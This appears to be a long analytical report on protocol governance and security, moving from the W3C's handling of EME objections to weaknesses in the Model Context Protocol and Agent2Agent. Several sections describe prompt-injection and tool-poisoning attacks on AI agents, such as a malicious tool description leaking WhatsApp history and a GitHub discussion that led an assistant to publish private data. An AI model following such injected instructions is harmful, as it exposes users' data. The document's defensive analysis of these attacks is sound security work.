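Leaving the module undefined has more clearly harmed small browser makers. In 2019 the developer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had taken four months to refuse him a Widevine licence for an open-source browser. Berners-Lee had considered the objection that small browser makers could be shut out answered, because some new browsers had obtained a module. But those browsers had the module owner's permission, and EME gave other developers no right to receive it.

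### Ruling on objections without a Director

Berners-Lee ruled on EME personally, although he often delegated such decisions to staff, according to Jaffe. The W3C later tested the Council that now makes these decisions. In the trials, members of the Advisory Board, the Technical Architecture Group and the W3C's staff ruled together under authority that Berners-Lee had delegated. W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023) describes one of the five trial cases, in which Mozilla, Apple and Google objected to a charter for a group working on captions. Google withdrew its objection after reaching an agreement with the group, and the Council ruled on the others. The W3C made the Council part of its formal process in 2023.

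Under the present procedure, a staff member first looks for a solution that nobody objects to. If there isn't one, they write a report that sets out both sides and lists the attempts to settle the dispute. The Council then decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote, and must publish its reasons. The W3C must also publish every formal objection to a decision about a public document, even if the objector has withdrawn it. W3C's guidance makes the objector responsible for making a convincing case, partly to keep disputes from taking too long.

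A Council might not have ruled differently on EME. In 2015 the TAG declared that W3C policy should ensure researchers can keep testing web technology, but Berners-Lee, who co-chaired the TAG, still overruled the request for a covenant. If a Council upholds an objection, the original decision lapses and the responsible group has to try again. The Council may suggest a remedy but cannot impose one, so the EFF would still have needed the companies to sign the covenant.

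The W3C's list contains ten completed cases under the formal process. The Council upheld only the objection about phone vibration and overruled objections in five cases. In three others, everyone eligible to sit on the Council either agreed to adopt the staff's recommendation or gave up their seat. The Council referred the last case, about a charter for privacy-preserving advertising technology, to the W3C's chief executive.

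## The Model Context Protocol: enforcement left to implementers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools, began inside Anthropic, whereas the W3C settled the scope of EME through years of reviews, objections and votes among its members. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and its competitors adopted it within months. The specification contains security principles, such as asking users' permission before an agent acts for them, but leaves enforcement to the people who build MCP products.

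In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported almost half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that most developers use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase during the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but a weakness in the protocol or its SDKs can now affect many products.

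### How a tool call works

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor with an AI model behind it. A server is a program that offers tools, like file search or messaging. It may run on the same computer or elsewhere on the internet. The host runs a separate client for each server to handle the connection.

Suppose a designer asks an AI assistant for pictures of otters from her company's photo library, which has an MCP server:

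1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The host gives the model the designer's request along with this list.
3. The model chooses the tool "search" and fills in "otters".
4. The host may ask the designer to approve the call.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which searches the library and returns the results.
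6. The host adds the results to the text the model is reading, and the model either answers the designer or calls another tool.

MCP governs the messages in steps 1 and 5. The other steps happen inside the host, where the server can't observe them. The server receives the same message in step 5 whether the designer approved the search, clicked "allow" without reading, or never saw a prompt.

### The security principles

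The specification's opening page asks hosts to obtain a user's explicit consent before calling any tool or sharing the user's data with a server. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the specification also warns that MCP can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". It then acknowledges that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The US National Security Agency quotes that sentence in its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

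The concession is technically sound. Only the host can ask the designer anything, so Saltzer, Reed and Clark would have left consent to the endpoints. But a specification can still set requirements for endpoints.

The MCP specification mostly words its consent rules as something weaker than requirements. It uses the IETF's keywords, which bind implementers only when capitalized, but its consent principles use a lower-case "must". The rule on its tools page is that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. A host that never asks for consent can therefore still conform.

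Mohiuddin writes in an individual draft submitted to the IETF that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. That is nearly true of consent, but other parts of the specification do have binding requirements. For example, servers MUST validate tool inputs, and the authorization rules contain dozens of MUSTs.

### Authorization in five versions

Authorization in MCP lets a remote server check that a client is allowed to act for a particular user. The first version had no rules for it and left clients and servers to agree on their own method. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP was originally designed for a single application using a server on the same computer, where a login would add little. But the first version also let clients reach servers over the web. Schiller had warned in 2002 that protocols outgrow the protected settings their designers have in mind.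 MCP's maintainers reached the same conclusion within four months, and in March 2025 they added authorization rules based on OAuth.

| Version | Main change to authorization | What stayed optional |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | Everything |
| March 2025 | Rules based on the draft of OAuth 2.1 | Authorization as a whole, and automatic client registration, which was a SHOULD |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server each token is for, and servers must reject tokens meant for others | Authorization as a whole, and automatic registration |
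| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a web address that holds their description | Authorization as a whole, and the new identification method, which was a SHOULD. Automatic registration dropped to a MAY |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the name of the authorization server if the response contains it, and must not reuse credentials at another one | Authorization as a whole, and the name itself, which authorization servers SHOULD send |

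The June 2025 change limited what a dishonest server could do with a user's bearer token. Under the new rule, a client requests a token that works at only one server, and every other server must refuse it. The client must name the intended server in its request even if the authorization server ignores the name, so the protection depends partly on software that MCP's maintainers do not control.

The same version came with separate security guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), which describes a danger in MCP servers that connect many clients to one outside service. The service treats them all as a single application, the MCP server, and may keep a record that a user has already approved it. An attacker who registers a new client with the MCP server may then be able to use that approval without the user seeing a new request. The maintainers' remedy is for the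 server to ask the user to approve each client separately.

The Model Context Protocol project wrote in its November 2025 specification that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". Products that support authorization over the web SHOULD follow the project's authorization rules, but products that use local servers SHOULD NOT, because a local server can take its credentials from the computer it runs on. A developer can therefore put a server on the open internet without a login and still conform to the specification. The July 2026 guidance on checking requests still applies only to "MCP servers that implement authorization".

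Under Schiller's policy on strong security, the IETF would not accept this in its own standards. MCP's position has some justification, since a server that gives weather forecasts to anyone has no reason to make people log in. But the NSA uses a weather server to show the risk. Someone deploys it without restrictions, and another developer later reuses it to handle information about the people or equipment at each location.

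The July 2026 version made the mandatory parts stricter. Its check on the authorization server's name defends against the OAuth mix-up attack. MCP is more exposed to this attack than most systems because one client typically deals with many servers. The maintainers admit that the check gives no protection if an honest authorization server omits its name, and they expect a future version to require clients to reject responses that omit it.

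The November 2025 rules already required OAuth 2.1 and PKCE, its protection against intercepted authorization codes, and neither version requires them for servers without authorization. Akamai, which sells web security services, therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the new version forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 rules.

### Starting a local server

A client starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file or settings screen on the user's computer. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), the basic text channels that programs on one machine use. This method needs no network connection or login. The server often runs with the same privileges as the client, so it can read and change whatever the client can. Adding a local server therefore carries the same risk as installing any other program.

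This is reasonable as long as the person who chooses the command also owns the computer. In 2026 the security company OX Security reported many products in which somebody else could choose it. In OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, the company describes four groups of flaws:

- Some web applications let visitors or registered users add an MCP server through a settings page, and ran whatever command they entered on the application's own machine. LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, did not even require attackers to have an account.
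- Two products, Flowise and Upsonic, allowed only certain programs to start. OX got around the restriction because the permitted programs could themselves start others.
- In coding assistants, hostile text that the model read could lead it to change the assistant's own MCP configuration. The editor Windsurf made the change without asking the user. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot all asked for at least one approval, although users might not understand what they were approving.
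- Some applications showed users only the option of a remote server, but their back-end software still accepted requests to start a local one.

OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, but OX counted only about 7,000 publicly reachable servers. OX also submitted a test package to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

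OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem in the protocol. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". It regarded the way stdio starts programs as a secure default, and thought developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it. Several others responded similarly, including the maintainers of LangChain's MCP adapters, Amazon's AWS Labs and NVIDIA. Some wrote that their product existed to run users' code, or that they supplied only the transport layer. Others relied on running the code in a sandbox. OX agreed that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but pointed out that attackers could still use the vendor's computers, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

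Anthropic's technical argument was stronger. An SDK receives a command from the application that uses it, and only the application can determine whether the computer's owner or a stranger typed it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports OX's complaint that a command runs even if the program it starts is not an MCP server, but a client can hardly discover this without starting the program. Smimite, whose company audited its own MCP server after reading the advisory, thought the finding was narrower than its headline, "The Mother of All AI Supply Chains". It concerns products that pass untrusted input to stdio, and does not make every MCP installation vulnerable.

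Some of OX's proposed remedies were more useful than others. It suggested that the SDKs should start only programs on an approved list, but its own successful attacks on Flowise and Upsonic show how easily such a list can fail. A list would also have to include the general-purpose programs that many local servers run on. Sandboxing every local server by default would limit the damage more effectively, but would break servers meant to work with the user's files unless users granted them access one by one. OX also suggested a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. This would not stop a careless developer, but it would take little effort and would warn developers who had not thought about where the command came from.

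The warning matters because many developers made the same mistake. Even MCP Inspector, the project's own testing tool, had a flaw of this kind, which its maintainers fixed in version 0.14.1. Like the programmers at MIT who trusted their gateways, many developers may not have realised that checking was up to them.

According to OX, Anthropic's only apparent response was to revise its security guidance to recommend using stdio adapters "with caution". The Model Context Protocol project's security policy, SECURITY.md, is much more specific. According to the project's summary of the policy, the SDK does not protect a client and a local server from each other. A malicious server can already run any code it likes because the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server. The maintainers treat a report that one can crash the other as an ordinary bug, but they still treat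 it as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the same code remotely or escape from a sandbox. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation themselves, because stdio "is not a sandbox".

This makes the missing protection an explicit non-goal. Under the Model Context Protocol project's current guidance, clients that offer to install a local server with one click MUST show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user to approve it. They SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox. Services that start local servers for a client elsewhere SHOULD do the same and require extra authorization for dangerous commands.

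The consent rule helps when an attacker tries to trick the owner of a computer, as in the coding assistants, but not in OX's first group, where the attacker fills in the form and would approve their own command. Those applications needed to restrict who may configure a server, which the guidance only recommends. Their developers were mainly at fault, but a MUST would have been easy to write and would have applied to all of them.

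### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

The second omission concerns what the model reads. Programmers read an ordinary web service's documentation once and then write code that calls the service. With MCP, the model reads each tool's description while it works and uses the description to decide what to do. Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model reads to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's description.

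Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes a 2025 demonstration in which a tool presented as supplying a "random fact of the day" caused an assistant to leak the entire message history of a user who had also connected a legitimate WhatsApp server. The model read the descriptions from both servers together, and the malicious one contained instructions for using the WhatsApp server. The attack did not rely on a programming error in either server. According to the NSA, the researchers, from the security firm Invariant Labs, also had their server show a harmless description at installation and change it later.

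The results of a call can carry instructions too. In another demonstration by Invariant Labs, the attacker wrote them in a public discussion on the code-hosting site GitHub. When a developer asked an assistant to look through the discussions, the assistant followed the instructions and copied information from the developer's private projects to a public page. The GitHub server worked as intended. The NSA blames the server's broad access, because the developer had let it read and write across all their projects, public and private.

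These attacks can succeed even when every honest party follows the MCP specification. The specification tells clients to distrust a server's claims about its tools unless they trust the server, and recommends that hosts confirm sensitive operations with the user and show what they are about to send. A host can skip the recommended steps and still conform. A host that follows them may show the user a request to a WhatsApp tool they trust, and only a careful reader would notice that the contents were wrong. The model has no reliable way to separate information from instructions when it receives both as text.

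MCP did not create this problem. An assistant that reads web pages or email has it without MCP, and no rule about the form of messages would remove it. It is therefore wrong to attribute every prompt injection through an MCP server to an omission in the protocol. Three related weaknesses, however, concern the protocol directly:

- **Changes after approval.** The NSA found that a server that users already trust can often change its tools or access more data without asking them again. The change may be an innocent improvement, and users often don't learn of it either way.
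- **Confusion between names.** Two servers can offer tools with the same name, and clients often cannot specify which one they mean. A malicious server can then answer calls intended for a trusted one.
- **Identity.** A client has no standard way to verify who wrote a server before it connects.

A protocol can help with all three. For example, it could give each approved set of tools a fingerprint and require clients to ask for approval again when the fingerprint changes. Individual products can also do this. In 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor fixed a flaw that had let someone change the command for an approved local server without a new approval. But if the protocol leaves this to individual products, each product's developers have to find the problem themselves.

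Some implementers have passed the responsibility on. HashiCorp makes Vault, which companies use to store passwords and keys. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns customers about tools that change after approval and servers that override each other's tools, but excludes problems with the underlying AI model from its threat model. The exclusion is understandable, because HashiCorp cannot fix other companies' models. But the MCP specification leaves safe use of tools to implementers, and HashiCorp in turn leaves the model's behaviour to the company that trained it. Model developers try to train their models to resist injected instructions, but none guarantees success.

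### The stateless core of July 2026

Until July 2026, a client and a remote server began by agreeing on a protocol version and telling each other which features they supported. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. A company that ran its server on many machines had to route each client's requests to the machine that held its session, or have all the machines share a session store.

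The maintainers removed the opening exchange and the session. Each request now contains the protocol version and the client's features, so any machine can answer it. The project said this was one of the changes developers requested most, because they wanted servers that were more reliable and easier to expand.

Many applications still have to keep data between calls. A shopping server, for example, has to track what is in the user's basket. The maintainers recommend that the server create a handle, such as a basket number, and return it to the model in a tool's result. The model then includes the handle in later calls. The maintainers argue that this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the handle, reason about it and pass it between tools.

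Anyone who obtains or guesses someone else's handle may be able to use it. Under the July 2026 guidance, servers MUST NOT accept a handle as proof of who is calling, and they SHOULD make handles impossible to guess and tie each one to its user. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the new version shifts critical security duties to developers and platform operators. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), a post for the foundation that now houses MCP, also acknowledges that the new version gives tool developers more responsibility.

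The shift is smaller than it sounds. A session identifier was never proof of identity either, and earlier guidance gave developers almost the same duties for protecting it. But the code for sessions was largely in one place, the part of the software that handled the connection, whereas now every author of a tool that needs memory has to design handles correctly. The model also never saw the session identifier, but it reads the handle alongside text from every other server. If that text contains injected instructions, the attacker may be able to make the model reveal the handle, so tying handles to users matters more than the word SHOULD suggests.

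Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) sets out the other changes, several of which also created duties:

| Change | New duty |
|---|---|
| A server that needs an answer from the user ends its reply with the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer | The server has to check any saved state that the client sends back, since the client could have altered it |
| Each web request names the tool in a header as well as in the message | The server has to reject requests in which the two disagree, or a gateway might approve one tool while the server runs another |
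| Lists of tools carry an expiry time and a label, public or private | The server has to label private lists correctly, or a shared cache might show them to other users |

The maintainers also strengthened one guarantee. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions recommended this restriction but did not require it. A malicious server can still ask a misleading question, but it has to wait for a request.

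The maintainers also began to retire sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to write something. From the first version, the security principles had called for users to approve each request and control the text the model received. The maintainers now advise developers whose servers need a model to connect them to one directly. Removing sampling closes one way for a server to misuse the user's model, but users also lose the chance to see what the server sends. Sampling will keep working for at least a year because a new policy requires the project to give developers twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

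Without sessions, the protocol also has no common way to show that several requests belong together. A proposal at the IETF would add sessions as a separate layer.

### Who decides what MCP guarantees

At first, Anthropic's engineers decided what the protocol contained. In 2025 the company opened the process, introducing the enhancement proposals, maintainers and vetoes that the project still uses. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added formal working groups and interest groups. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation owns the project, but the maintainers still decide its technical content.

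Two rules that accompanied the July 2026 version affect how a new guarantee can enter the protocol. Under the first, a proposal that changes the standard can no longer become final until the project has a test for it in its conformance suite, the set of checks it runs on official SDKs. A test can show that a client rejects a response with the wrong server name, but not that a user understood a request for consent. The rule should make the guarantees the project adopts more dependable, but it also favours those a machine can check.

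The second rule gives extensions a formal path, so that new features can be tested outside the core protocol before they are added to it, if they ever are. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but extensions are optional by definition, so a malicious server can choose not to support a security feature introduced as one.

MCP has no counterpart to the IETF's security directorate or its required security section, so most questions about missing protections start with the Security Interest Group. The group is open to anyone and meets monthly. The MCP project has published a list of what the group may and may not work on.

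| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Establishing who wrote a server before a client uses it | How OAuth works, including client registration and tokens |
| The origin and integrity of local server software | Encryption of the connection |
| Changes to a tool after a user has approved it | The design of labels that describe what a tool does |
| Records of what a tool did and on whose authority | Running the project's registry of servers |
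| Isolation of local servers | Instructions for securing particular products |

The first column is close to a list of the guarantees that MCP lacks, so the project is on record as knowing about them. The second column mostly assigns work to other groups with more expertise. But the interest group can only examine a problem and pass it to whoever is responsible for the solution. For misleading tool descriptions, it can state what security requires of the labels, while a different group designs them. Neither column mentions prompt injection by name.

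This division of labour can work if each receiving group accepts the problem as its own. It also depends on volunteers, and their scarcity was a concern at the IAB's 1997 workshop. On its page, the project asks for people who will help move proposals forward, not only observe.

Outside bodies have supplied some of the missing analysis. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved in January 2026, divides the threats to MCP into twelve categories. In it, CoSAI sets out to give advice for existing products and to identify where the protocol itself may have to change. The Security Interest Group's scope includes working with CoSAI on such guidance.

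### Surveys of deployed servers

Several security companies have scanned MCP servers to see how well implementers have done the work that the protocol leaves to them:

| Company | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | Servers open to the internet | 492 had neither authentication nor encryption, and they exposed 1,402 tools |
| Astrix Security | More than 5,200 server implementations | 8.5% used OAuth, and 53% relied on long-lived keys that do not change |
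| BlueRock | More than 7,500 servers | 36.7% had a flaw that could let an attacker make the server contact other machines on its behalf |
| AgentSeal | 1,808 servers | 66% had at least one security finding |

The low share of OAuth in the Astrix figures is partly a result of the specification, because the sample includes many local servers. Under the specification, local servers should not use MCP's OAuth procedure and should take their credentials from the computer they run on, which in practice often means a fixed key. Long-lived keys are still dangerous, because a thief can use one until somebody replaces it.

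Trend Micro's result is the clearest evidence that the optional rules did harm. The servers it counted were on the open internet, where authorization matters most, but their operators had left it out. Many gave direct access to databases and cloud systems. The company did not report what share of all public servers these were, so its count does not show how common the mistake is.

The other two surveys provide less evidence about the protocol. The flaw BlueRock reported is an old one in web software, and a server can have it whether or not it uses MCP. AgentSeal's total combines findings of very different severity. All four companies sell security products or services. Automated scans can also report flaws that no attacker could reach. None of the surveys measured how often criminals have used these weaknesses.

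### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published its guidance on MCP, which it presented as a way to reduce risk while supporting innovation (NSA, 2026). The agency wrote that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and compared the protocol's "flexible and underspecified design" with that of early web protocols. It judged MCP's security to be uneven and dependent on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

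Besides weaknesses in approval and access, the NSA criticised the MCP specification for giving only basic advice on logging. As a result, many products record little or nothing, and after an attack nobody can work out what an agent did. The agency also warned that an attacker could overload a server with legitimate but very demanding requests, which are hard to tell from ordinary heavy use.

The NSA's guidance is less reliable on tokens. The agency wrote that the core specification sets no requirements for how long tokens last or how often they change, but the November 2025 authorization rules do include one. Authorization servers MUST replace the longer-lived tokens that some clients use to obtain new ones, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. The rules only recommend a short life for ordinary access tokens, so the NSA's broader criticism holds.

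Most of its recommendations are for organisations that use MCP. They should:

- choose server software that somebody still maintains
- keep tools that handle public data apart from tools that handle sensitive data
- run tools in a sandbox with as few privileges as possible
- treat the output of every tool as untrusted, even if they have checked the tool before
- log each call, with its inputs and the identity behind it
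- scan their networks for MCP servers that nobody approved

A careful organisation can do all this without any change to the protocol, which supports the maintainers' view that implementers should handle much of MCP's security. Organisations with few security staff will find it harder, and the developers who put 492 unprotected servers on the internet probably had not done so.

The NSA also recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to the messages themselves. MCP relies on TLS, which protects messages only as far as the next machine that decrypts them. An organisation that controls both the client and the server can add signatures on its own. When the two come from different makers, they need a common format so that the server can check the client's signatures, and MCP does not define one.

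## The Agent2Agent protocol: agents that cannot inspect one another

MCP connects an agent to tools, whereas the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other, often ones built and run by different companies. A bank's assistant might use MCP to search the bank's own records and A2A to ask a law firm's agent for a compliance review. The MCP server returns data for the assistant to interpret, but the law firm's agent plans the review itself, uses its own tools and returns a finished opinion.

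Google launched A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June (THE Journal, *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability*, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025 and that version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that already housed MCP. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps.

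A technical steering committee with representatives from AWS, Cisco, Google and other companies backs the protocol, according to Microsoft (2026). The programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026) lists a talk in which two maintainers describe version 1.0 as a deliberate choice of "maturity over reinvention". The protocol's designers used existing web standards for security instead of inventing new ones.

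### Opaque execution

A client agent sends a message to a remote agent. The remote agent either answers directly or creates a task, which the client tracks by its identifier. The task may pause because the remote agent needs more information or permission. If the task succeeds, the remote agent returns its output, such as a document or a table, as an "artifact".

The client sees the messages, the task's state and the artifact, but not how the remote agent produced the artifact. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution". Agents work together based on the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools.

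Keeping agents opaque to one another lets companies cooperate without agreeing on a model or a programming framework, and without revealing trade secrets to a partner that may also be a competitor. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* adds that opacity fits ordinary web security, in which a client never sees inside the server. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026), a developer's account, explains that Schifter's company, the cloud data platform Eon, wanted customers to be able to plug their own agents into its assistant, and Eon would never see those agents' source code.

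The client gives up any way to verify how the remote agent did the work. If the law firm's agent reports that a contract has no problems, the bank's assistant cannot tell whether the agent read the contract, or whether it sent a copy to someone else. The bank would have the same difficulty with any outside supplier, and would rely on a legal agreement and the supplier's reputation. But A2A lets software find and choose agents from the agents' own descriptions, possibly before anyone has signed an agreement.

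### The Agent Card and its signature

An agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file that it usually publishes at a standard address on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, including the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where other agents can reach it. A signature is optional. The card can also state how clients must log in.

To sign a card, the publisher puts its contents into a standard order and layout, so that formatting differences don't affect the signature, and signs it with a private key. A client puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the card's address or skills, the check fails.

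Without this check, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes this attack and another in which the card's descriptions contain instructions for the client's model, much like MCP's poisoned tool descriptions. A signature stops the first attack if the client requires one and knows which key to trust, but it does not stop the second if the attacker is the card's genuine publisher. Ghumare also notes that a client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

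The login covers one hop, a direct connection between two agents. A2A uses standard methods such as OAuth tokens and sends the credentials alongside the message rather than inside it. Each agent can therefore identify its caller, but the protocol does not identify who called that caller.

### How A2ABreak searched the specification

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, looked for attacks that work even when every party follows version 1.0.0 of the specification. They used Anthropic's Claude models for most of the work and checked the results by hand between stages:

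1. One pass extracted the definitions from the text and another extracted the rules that use words such as MUST and SHOULD. After merging the two sets and checking them against the specification, the researchers had 929 statements.
2. Of these, 283 described a change from one state to another. The researchers combined them into a finite-state machine, a map of every state an interaction can be in and every event that moves it to another. The map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
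3. A model searched the map for problems such as a sensitive step with no authorization check. Five runs produced 17 different candidates.
4. A second automated pass tried to refute each candidate and rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack.

Lotfi and colleagues define a protocol vulnerability as a sequence of steps that the protocol allows, a security property that the sequence violates, and a missing mechanism that would have prevented the violation. The property must be a goal stated in the specification, and no rule of any strength may block the sequence. They also assume that everyone obeys every SHOULD as well as every MUST and switches on every optional protection, including card signatures, so no finding depends on a party ignoring a recommendation.

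Of the 15 distinct candidates, 11 were confirmed as weaknesses, a precision of 73.3%. The study also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that a method finds. That score implies a recall of 100%, but the researchers could count only weaknesses that their own system had proposed, so the score does not show how many the system missed. In a separate test on 14 protocols with known state maps, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so it may also have missed parts of A2A.

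As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, and the same review process rejected all of them, mostly because existing rules prevented them. This suggests that building the map first helped the model notice those rules, although the baseline had two runs and the full method had five. One run of the full method cost about $41.

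| Stage | Weakness that survives full compliance |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody vouches for the skills an agent claims |
| Discovery | The rules do not settle which keys to trust for card signatures |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Doing the work | Live updates can continue after a client loses access |
| Doing the work | Nothing protects the integrity of results that arrive in pieces |
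| Doing the work | Simultaneous requests can make an earlier check out of date |
| Doing the work | Nobody verifies the web address to which an agent sends notifications |
| Pausing | Permission can grow beyond what the user meant to grant |
| Pausing | The original requester's identity disappears along a chain of agents |
| Pausing | Agents that delegate to each other in a circle can wait forever |
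| Pausing | A paused task has no time limit |

Lotfi and colleagues call *A2ABreak* the first rigorous systematic security analysis of A2A, but *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) had already presented a security evaluation with six concrete attacks. The studies complement each other because *A2ASecBench* tests running systems, while *A2ABreak* examines the text that all systems share and did not test any particular product.

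The 11 findings therefore show that a product can follow every rule and still be vulnerable, but not that every conforming product is. A careful developer can add a time limit or an extra check without breaking any rule. The researchers also decided that a vague statement leaving something to implementers does not count as a deliberate exclusion. The maintainers could reasonably dispute this, since the specification leaves each agent to define its own authorization boundaries.

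### Entering someone else's conversation

An A2A client can group related tasks under a context identifier so the remote agent can use earlier parts of the conversation. The specification requires the agent to check who may see each task, but not who owns each context. Suppose a supplier's agent is negotiating prices with two customers. If one customer learns the other's context identifier, it can start a new task in that conversation. The agent may then answer using what the other customer told it. It may also use the intruder's messages when it next answers the other customer.

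A server can make this attack difficult by creating long random identifiers, but the specification also lets servers accept identifiers that clients make up. Schifter's team at Eon needed a remote agent to know which employee was asking a question, because the answer could depend on that person's role. A2A had no standard place for this, so the team put the user's name in the context identifier. Schifter warned that this works only because Eon controls both ends. An outsider who could choose the identifier could insert someone else's name.

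Lotfi and colleagues proposed that the server record who created each context and reject anyone the owner has not authorised. The contributor amit-raut had found the same weakness in an earlier version of the project's Python software kit and submitted an ownership check in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*. The Java kit has gained related protections for tasks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) describes a new way to authorise access separately for each user, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* describes an access check on tasks that a message refers to.

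### A chain of three agents

Suppose Maria, who works for a manufacturer, asks her company's assistant for a report on a supplier. The assistant, agent A, delegates the research to agent B at another company, and B delegates part of it to agent C:

1. Maria logs in to A, so A knows who she is.
2. A sends the task to B using A's own credentials. B can verify that the request came from A, but the protocol does not pass on Maria's identity.
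3. B sends a task to C using B's credentials. C can verify only that the request came from B.
4. C needs access to Maria's company's files, so it changes its task to the state "authorization required".
5. B does the same with its own task, and so does A. Maria receives a request for permission that appears to come from A.
6. Maria obtains a credential from the system that controls the files and supplies it. That system has no standard information about the chain either.

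B could write "I am acting for Maria" in its message to C, but C would have no evidence beyond B's claim. Checking B's signed card would not help, because the signature confirms who B is but not who asked B to act. Task identifiers don't link the successive requests either. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains that in its system each agent that passes on work creates a new task and context identifier for the request it receives.

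If B is malicious, it can exploit the confusion to collect credentials. The specification advises sending credentials outside the A2A messages, over a channel that the requesting agent controls, so that agents in between cannot read them. But Maria's request does not identify C, so she has no reliable way to find C's channel. If the credential passes through B, B can keep and reuse it.

Lotfi and colleagues proposed a signed token that names the original user and every agent in the chain. Before acting, C would check that Maria had authorised A and that A had authorised B. The token should also work only for its intended recipient, for example through DPoP, the OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key. They built formal models of this problem, context injection and false skill claims. In each model, a checking program found an attack under A2A's existing protections, but not after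 they added the proposed mechanism.

This fix resembles BGPsec's signed routes and would have a similar weakness. If an agent in the middle does not support the token, the agents after it cannot verify the earlier part of the chain. But an A2A chain is much smaller than the internet's routing system, and a company can refuse to delegate sensitive work to agents that do not support the token.

### The maintainers' response

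Lotfi and colleagues told the maintainers about the two findings they considered most severe, context injection and identity loss. The steering committee replied and is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

A change to the working draft predates the study. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity services for agents, quotes the changed passage in August 2026. Under the draft, agents MUST NOT treat a pause for authorization as permission. They also must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for it. The draft leaves the permission's scope, duration and withdrawal to those three sources.

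The draft gives C no way to identify Maria, and it explicitly lists defining what her approval covers as a non-goal. AGNTCY found that A2A messages also have no field for the skill a client wants to use, so the remote agent has to infer it from ordinary language. An automatic rule that lets an agent restart a service but not delete it therefore has no named action to check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the action. A client could declare anything, so the declaration should only narrow the client's existing permissions.

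### Comparisons with other agent protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less established protocols. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents identities that do not depend on a central registry. The paper identifies twelve protocol-level risks and rates the likelihood and impact of each while developers create, operate and update a system. It notes that Agora's design assumes cooperative participants and defines no threat model. The ratings are qualitative judgements, but the paper also measures one MCP problem, in which a client connected to several servers runs a tool from the wrong one.

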